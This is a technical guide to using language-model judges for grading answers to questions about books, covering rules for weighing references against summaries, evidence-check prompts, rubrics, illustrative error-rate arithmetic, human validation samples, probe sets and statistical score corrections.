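> Mark the candidate answer correct if it means the same as any one of the reference answers. If it doesn't, look in the summary for a sentence that supports it as an answer to the question. If you find one, copy it and mark the answer correct. If you don't, mark the answer wrong, even if you believe it is correct.

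If the document decides and the references are examples, it could read:

> The reference answers are examples of good answers and may be incomplete or mistaken. Mark the candidate answer correct if it answers the question and the document supports it, even if it matches no reference. Mark it wrong if the document contradicts it, even if it matches a reference. Copy the passage you relied on. If the document doesn't show whether the answer is correct, reply "cannot tell".

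The table shows how the three rules apply to answers about Zuleika and Indefer Jones, and to a true detail that appears only in a book's full text.

| Candidate answer | References always decide | References decide unless the summary supports the candidate | The document decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By rail" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "The nephew was his only male relative" | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
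| "All of the undergraduates" | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| A true detail missing from the references and the summary | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Under the middle rule, the summary can lead the judge to accept more answers but not to reject one that matches a reference. The judge therefore still accepts the answer about the undergraduates, which matches a faulty reference. But the rule also limits the harm a bad summary can do. If a dataset pairs a book with the summary of another book, the judge will find support for few extra answers and otherwise grade as if it had only the references. Under the document rule, the same mix-up could make it reject nearly everything. The document rule is best kept for cases where the judge has the right passages or the whole text, and someone has checked that they belong to the question.

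### Matching first, then checking the evidence

The middle rule works better as two separate calls than as one long instruction. In the first call, the judge sees the question, the references and the candidate, and replies "match" or "no match". Only the non-matches go to a second call, which shows the question, the candidate and the summary:

> Does the summary support the candidate answer to the question? Reply "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". For "supported" or "contradicted", copy the sentence from the summary that shows this. If no sentence does, reply "cannot tell", whatever you believe about the answer.

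The second call leaves out the references because they are no longer needed, and because the judge in Kumar and colleagues' test relied mainly on the reference when it also had a better text. A program can then check that the copied sentence occurs in the summary, and change the verdict to "cannot tell" if it doesn't. This catches invented quotations, but a person still has to read a sample to see whether the sentences support the answers.

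In a two-step grader, the matching call should be strict. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) grades NarrativeQA answers with a strict prompt that looks for full matches and a permissive one that also recognises partial matches. It compares the answer with each reference and keeps the highest rating. Partial matches should go to the evidence check, as should answers that match a reference but add a substantial claim. A lenient matching call would accept these answers without the evidence check.

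*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) is a precedent for making the second step selective. It had two open models grade each answer against the references and called a third judge only when they disagreed. In all 16 combinations of system and dataset, this agreed with human graders better than any single judge did. It also gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of all three judges on every answer, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

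An answer that matches a faulty reference never reaches the evidence check, although the summary might have exposed the error. Sending a random sample of the matches to the check would show how common this is. If the summary contradicts many of them, the references need correcting before anyone uses the scores.

The saving can still be worthwhile. If 600 of 1,000 answers match a reference, the grader makes 1,400 calls instead of 1,000, but only 400 of them include a summary. At 650 tokens each, the summaries take up 260,000 tokens instead of 650,000.

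"Cannot tell" means the judge lacks the evidence to grade an answer, so it needs a separate code from "not attempted", which means the system declined to answer. The developer can have "cannot tell" answers checked by a search of the full text or by a person. If neither is practical, they count as wrong under the rule, but the report should say how many there are. For instance, with 665 accepted answers and 30 unresolved ones, the score could be as high as 695.

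Every "supported" verdict is an override, so the log should record the question, the candidate, the references, the copied sentence, and the versions of the judge model, the prompt and the summary. Without this record, a developer who finds a bad override can't tell whether the model, the prompt or the summary caused it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) similarly fixes the instructions for grading written texts by turning a general rubric into a checklist, specifying the kind of evidence each item needs, and locking the result under a version number and a hash (a code that changes if anyone edits the text).

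### A five-point rubric that credits unlisted answers

LiteraryQA's rubric gives the top grade only to answers that repeat or paraphrase a reference, so an answer that only the summary supports has no clear grade. The version below keeps five grades but allows either a reference or the summary to support an answer.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Answers the whole question, and a reference or the summary supports everything in it |
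| 4 | Answers the whole question with support, but adds a minor detail that neither text confirms or contradicts |
| 3 | Gets the main point right, but omits part of what the question asks, gets a secondary detail wrong or adds a major claim without support |
| 2 | Gets the main point wrong, but includes a supported fact that is relevant to the question |
| 1 | Gets the main point wrong and includes nothing relevant, or doesn't address the question |
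| Cannot tell | Makes a main point that neither text supports or contradicts |

The answer that Indefer Jones's nephew was his only male relative now earns a 5. With the original references, "on a special train to London" earns a 4, since the printed part of the summary confirms the train but gives no destination. The instructions should also say that a reference counts only if it answers the question, so that "All of the undergraduates" correctly earns a 1. "Cannot tell" stays outside the scale, because counting it as a 1 or a 3 in the average would treat missing evidence as a judgment about the answer.

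Grade 3 depends partly on completeness, and a judge may not check for it just because the prompt mentions it. In one of Zhang's smaller tests, with 50 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 78% of the labels when it checked the candidate's claims one by one. Rewording the prompt to ask for completeness did not change that figure, while prompts that had the judge grade the answer as a whole reached 88% to 94%. Having the judge list what the question asks for and then look for each part in the answer is probably safer.

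### When a binary verdict is better

For most short questions, people want to know what share of the answers is correct, and a binary verdict gives this directly. Badshah and Sajjad chose a binary verdict because it clearly separates right from wrong answers and leaves less room for interpretation. A five-point average is harder to interpret. A system that earns a 3 on every question has the same average as one that earns a 5 on half and a 1 on the rest, but the second is far more useful to someone who can recognise its failures.

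A scale is more informative when answers have several parts or run to several paragraphs, because under a binary verdict a nearly complete answer would count the same as a worthless one. A developer who needs both grades and binary verdicts can collect grades and convert them, for example by counting 4 and 5 as correct. The developer should fix the pass mark before anyone sees the scores, since moving it afterwards could change which system wins.

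### How the evidence check changes a score

These figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. A system answers 1,000 questions, and 600 of its answers match a reference and are correct. Of the other 400, 60 are correct but missing from the references and 340 are wrong, so the true score is 660. The evidence check accepts 80% of the 60 correct answers and either 5% or 20% of the 340 wrong ones.

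| | References only | Check accepts 5% of wrong answers | Check accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match a reference | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Unlisted correct answers accepted | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 17 | 68 |
| Score (true score: 660) | 600 | 665 | 716 |
| Answers with the wrong grade | 60 | 29 | 80 |

The score of 665 is close to the truth partly by luck, because 17 false accepts nearly cancel 12 false rejects. But the check also halves the number of wrong grades. At 20%, the score is almost as far from the truth as it was with references alone, but in the other direction, and more grades are wrong than before.

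The false-accept rate matters so much because wrong answers greatly outnumber unlisted correct ones. The check corrects 48 grades, but it also accepts some of the 340 wrong answers, so it reduces the number of wrong grades only if the false-accept rate is below 48/340, or about 14%. For a weaker system with 640 wrong answers and the same 60 unlisted correct ones, the limit would be 7.5%. An instruction that makes the judge slightly more generous can therefore spoil more grades than it corrects.

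*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the same effect for judges in general. If θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the expected score is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

In the 5% case, q₁ is 648/660 and q₀ is 0.95, which gives 0.665. The paper's own example is a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. That judge would give a score of 60% to a system whose true score is 50%, and 84% to one whose true score is 90%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the better system still scores higher.

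### When the errors reverse a ranking

The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are similar for both systems. Suppose System B is slightly better than System A from the example above.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match a reference | 600 | 620 |
| Unlisted correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 340 | 320 |
| True score | 660 | 680 |
| Score if the check accepts 5% of each system's wrong answers | 665 | 684 |
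| Score if it accepts 20% of A's and 5% of B's | 716 | 684 |

B keeps its lead if the check accepts A's and B's wrong answers at the same rate, but the unequal rates put A 32 answers ahead when it is really 20 behind. A smaller difference would also change the order, since A overtakes B once the check accepts more than 10.6% of A's wrong answers.

Such a difference could arise if A's mistakes involve characters and events from the summary, so that the judge can easily find a sentence that seems to support them, while B's mistakes are entirely invented. It could also arise if A's mistakes match the judge's own more often than B's do. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can produce a false claim about which is better. It also advises against assuming, without justification, that error rates measured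 on one model's answers apply to another's.

The override log makes this problem easier to notice. B leads by 620 to 600 on references alone, but the evidence check then adds 116 answers to A's score and only 64 to B's, which puts A ahead. A reversal that comes entirely from overrides is a reason to read them before publishing the ranking. Reading them here would show that 68 of A's 116 cite a sentence that doesn't support the answer.

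## Testing a judge before relying on its scores

A judge that grades one dataset well may grade another badly. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders (κ) was 0.84 on one test of instruction following and −0.24 on a test of conversation safety. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human grades for the task at hand, and warn that people and models may agree only because they share a bias.

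### Grading a sample by hand

The sample should include answers from every system in the comparison. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, checked its judge against human labels for 300 answers, with a third annotator to settle disagreements. It published the full table of right and wrong verdicts, and the judge was right 92.7% of the time. But all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the check can't show whether the judge is more lenient with another system.

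A random sample contains few of the answers that are hardest to grade. In the example from the previous section, only 60 of System A's 1,000 answers are correct but missing from the references, so 300 random answers would include about 18 of them. Sampling 100 of the 600 answers that match a reference and 200 of the 400 that don't would include about 30, along with about 170 wrong answers. Any figure for the whole system must then give each sampled match a weight of six and each non-match a weight of two, because they represent that many answers.

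At least two people should grade each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of anomaly-detection assistants, instead showed experts the judge's score and explanation for 370 answers and asked whether they agreed. The researchers wanted to spare them from scoring five qualities per answer. But *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that people who saw a number first gave ratings that were closer to it and generally more consistent. Asking people to agree or disagree can therefore make both the judge and the human grades look more reliable than they are. It also saves little time when the answers are short and the verdict is binary.

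Agreement between human graders provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with them. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers reached a κ of 0.82 with each other, while the judge reached 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Most of the judge's mistakes were false accepts. *BLUEX v2* considers leniency better than strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, but its sample of five models and 11 exam subquestions was too small to show that every model benefited equally.

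For each system, the developer should calculate the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates, κ, and the difference between the judge's score and the human score, then use Kendall's τ to summarise the ranking. Each of these figures needs an interval. If the judge accepts 34 of the 170 wrong answers, its false-accept rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 26%. The evidence check in the earlier example reduced the number of wrong grades only if that rate was below 14%, so even this sample is barely large enough to show whether the check is worth using.

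Questions about the same book aren't independent, since one bad summary can spoil the grades for all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem, in review comments on the same scientific paper, by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. A developer working with novels can resample whole books. If the results lead to a new prompt, it needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because the old sample helped to shape it.

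### Separating the effects of the summary

A crossed design shows whether higher agreement comes from the judge or from the human grades. The judge grades every sampled answer both with and without the summary. One group of people grades the answers with the summary, and another grades them without it. Comparing each set of judge grades with each set of human grades gives four agreement rates. The percentages below are made up to show the main patterns.

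| What the summary did | Neither has it | Only the judge has it | Only the people have it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the judge accept correct answers that the references lack | 90% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Helped the judge apply the references | 80% | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Made the human grades easier to match, without changing the judge | 80% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Misled the judge | 88% | 80% | 88% | 80% |

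To find out whether the judge became better at recognising correct answers, an evaluator has to compare the last two columns, where the informed human grades stay fixed. Comparing only the first and last columns would lead to the wrong conclusion in two of these rows. In the first row, agreement stays at 90% even though the judge did what the summary was meant to make it do. In the third, agreement rises by eight points although the judge's verdicts are the same. Bonomo and colleagues collected the grades for all four comparisons but published only two correlations per judge and dataset.

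Real results will mix these patterns, so it also helps to count how many verdicts the summary changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Another run can allow the judge to depart from the references without giving it a summary, so that any change comes from the instruction alone.

### Probe sets

A random sample may contain few cases of a particular failure. A probe set consists of items built to provoke one failure, with the right verdict known in advance.

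| Probe | How to build it | Right verdict | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped reference | Replace the reference with a false one, then grade an answer that matches it and one that gives the truth | If references always decide, accept the first and reject the second | Grading by the judge's own belief |
| Summary with one altered fact | Change Zuleika's train to a steamboat, and run the evidence check on both answers | "Steamboat" supported, "train" contradicted | Recalling the novel, or reading the summary carelessly |
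| Summary from another book | Exchange the summaries of two books | "Cannot tell" for nearly every answer | Finding support where there is none, or treating silence as contradiction |
| Plausible wrong answers | Put characters from the summary in the wrong roles | Wrong | False accepts |
| Correct answers missing from the references | Hide one of two references that differ in substance, and grade it as a candidate | Correct, if the summary supports it | False rejects |

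The first probe can follow the swapped-reference test in *Judging Against the Reference*, in which people also checked every item. A control set that uses the judge's own wrong answers as references helps show why a judge fails. A judge that fails only when the reference conflicts with its own answer is overriding the reference, but one that also fails on the control set may not be following the instructions at all.

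Fifty items per probe will expose a serious weakness but can't rule out a small one. A judge that fails 6% of such items would get all 50 right about 5% of the time. Failure rates on probes shouldn't go into the correction below, because probe items are deliberately harder than ordinary answers.

### Reading the override log

The easiest first check is each system's override rate, which in the earlier example was 11.6% for System A and 6.4% for System B. A higher rate may be legitimate, since a system that words its answers freely or detects more detail will give more correct answers that the reference doesn't list.

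Sorting the log by question shows where several systems gave the same answer that isn't in the references. If the summary supports that answer, the developer can add it. Sorting by book may reveal a cluster of overrides caused by poor references or the wrong summary.

Someone then has to read a random sample from each system and check whether the copied sentence supports the answer. In the example, 68 of System A's 116 overrides were unsupported, so a sample of 30 would contain about 18 unsupported overrides. False rejects can't be found from the log, so the reader also needs a sample of answers marked "wrong" or "cannot tell".

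### Correcting a score

A human-graded sample can also correct the judge's score. If p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers that it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the true share of correct answers is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by taking the equation for the judge's expected score, given in the previous section, and solving for θ.

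The judge accepted 716 of System A's 1,000 answers, so p is 0.716. In the human-graded sample, it rejected 136 of 170 wrong answers, so q₀ is 0.80. It accepted all 100 sampled matches and 24 of the 30 unlisted correct answers. With the weights,

q₁ = (6 × 100 + 2 × 24) / (6 × 100 + 2 × 30) = 648 / 660 = 0.982

and θ = 0.516 / 0.782 = 0.66, which is the true score. Without the weights, q₁ would be 124/130, or 0.954, and the corrected score 68.4%. That error is larger than the two-point gap between Systems A and B.

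The judge's error rates need to be measured separately for system B. The judge gave B 68.4%, which B's own rates correct to the true 68%, while A's rates would change it to 61.9%. The raw scores wrongly put A ahead by 3.2 points, and correcting both systems with A's rates increases that lead to 4.1 points, because the formula divides the difference by q₀ + q₁ − 1. This denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, so the division magnifies any error more when the judge is worse.

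*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a severe case on biology questions, in which the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 3 12B 12.7 points below Qwen 2.5 7B even though Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to a tie, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The paper recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the J values, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

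*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the division. It adds the average difference between the human and judge grades in the sample to the judge's overall score. In System A's weighted sample, people's acceptance rate was 5.6 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected score is 71.6 − 5.6 = 66.0. On the biology questions, a refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval didn't include the true lead of 4.8. Prediction-powered inference is probably the safer default, although it can't make a very poor judge trustworthy.

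### How large the sample must be

If the judge grades n answers, and the human-graded sample contains m₀ wrong and m₁ correct ones, the variance of the score from the Rogan–Gladen formula is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

This assumes random samples of wrong and correct answers. Having the judge grade more answers reduces only the first term. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests grading a pilot of about ten wrong and ten correct answers, then choosing the mix of the remaining answers to make the interval as narrow as possible. For System A's error rates, the best mix is about three wrong answers for every two correct ones.

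The paper also states that about 200 graded answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but its example has a corrected score of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same judge and a corrected score of 50%, 200 graded answers give a margin of about nine points either way. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 graded items for each of two conditions, and its interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

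### The limit on savings

A developer might hope that a good correction would make most human grading unnecessary. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this is impossible when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. Their result covers unbiased corrections that use a random sample of human grades and treat the judge as a black box. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades on one system's answers, such a correction can make the human sample worth at most

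1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its size. When the judge's agreement with the human grades is at least 50% but no higher than the system's accuracy, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the limit is two. An evaluator who would need 400 human grades without a judge still needs at least 200 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

References can raise this limit by making an answer easier to grade than to produce. In the example, the judge gives the right verdict on 92% of System A's answers, while A is right on only 66%. ρ² is then about 0.67, so a human grade could be worth up to three. But if a system answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge agrees with people on 94%, the limit of two applies again. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving in human grades was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker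 Llama 2 7B.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement guarantees little about a ranking. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of each system's answers, then without further information we can be sure which of two systems is better only if their scores differ by more than ten points.

Sampling matches and non-matches separately can improve the estimate more than correcting the judge's score. In System A's sample, people accepted all 100 matches and 30 of the 200 non-matches, so human grades alone give an estimate of 600 + 0.15 × 400 = 660 correct answers. If all the matches are correct, the margin of error is about 14 answers. Adding the average human–judge difference to the judge's score gives the same estimate, but with a margin of about 17, because the evidence check makes many mistakes on the non-matches. Here the matching step makes the sampling more efficient, but the evidence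 check doesn't improve the estimate of the overall score.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With a small sample, the estimated error rates may be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts these estimates to a plausible range. It uses *constrained maximum likelihood estimation*, which searches for the values of θ, q₁ and q₀ that make the observed grades most probable.

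Suppose that the human-graded sample contains a correct answers that the judge accepted, b correct ones that it rejected, c wrong ones that it accepted and d wrong ones that it rejected. Among the other answers, the judge accepted s and rejected t. The method maximises

a ln(θq₁) + b ln(θ(1 − q₁)) + c ln((1 − θ)(1 − q₀)) + d ln((1 − θ)q₀) + s ln p + t ln(1 − p)

where p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). The first four terms use the human-graded answers and the last two use those that only the judge graded.

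The limits on q₁ and q₀ are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-graded sample, so they narrow as the sample grows. If the judge rejected 18 of 20 wrong answers, q₀ must lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. If it rejected 180 of 200, the range is about 0.87 to 0.92.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections, which makes the typical error only about 5% smaller. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group brought the reduction in mean squared error to about 30% in the best case. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

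These limits introduce some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true rate. Shen and colleagues show that if the limits are fixed and wrong, the bias remains as the sample grows, so an unconstrained estimate eventually does better. For a system that is usually right, a wrong limit on q₁ does the most damage. Their theory doesn't cover limits calculated from the same human grades that the estimate uses, although such limits worked well in their tests. The method still needs human grades for each system and hasn't been tested on short answers to questions, so it is a refinement to try when human grades are very scarce.

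### What to publish with a score

Readers need the exact version of the judge model, because the family name alone is not enough for another team to reproduce a score. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) compared judges from the GPT-5.4 family. On one test set, agreement (κ) was 0.72 between the mini and full versions, but only 0.48 in a comparison involving the smaller nano version.

It is just as important to report the full prompt, the texts that the judge received and the rule for conflicts between them. Under the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers should also state whether a model graded outputs, annotated data or did both. Readers could then see whether the judge had also written or corrected the references.

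The remaining figures belong next to the score, separately for each system. For System A, a short statement could read:

> The judge accepted 71.6% of the answers, and the score corrected for its errors is 66.0%. The judge received the question, the references and, for answers that matched no reference, a summary. It overrode the references on 11.6% of answers. Two people graded 300 answers without seeing its verdicts. By their grades, it accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of correct ones.

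The published version should add the interval for the corrected score and state whether the interval covers only these answers or also allows for new questions and books. It should also give the number of "cannot tell" verdicts and explain how they affect the score. Publishing the human grades and the override log would let another team recalculate the error rates and check the overrides that decided a close ranking.
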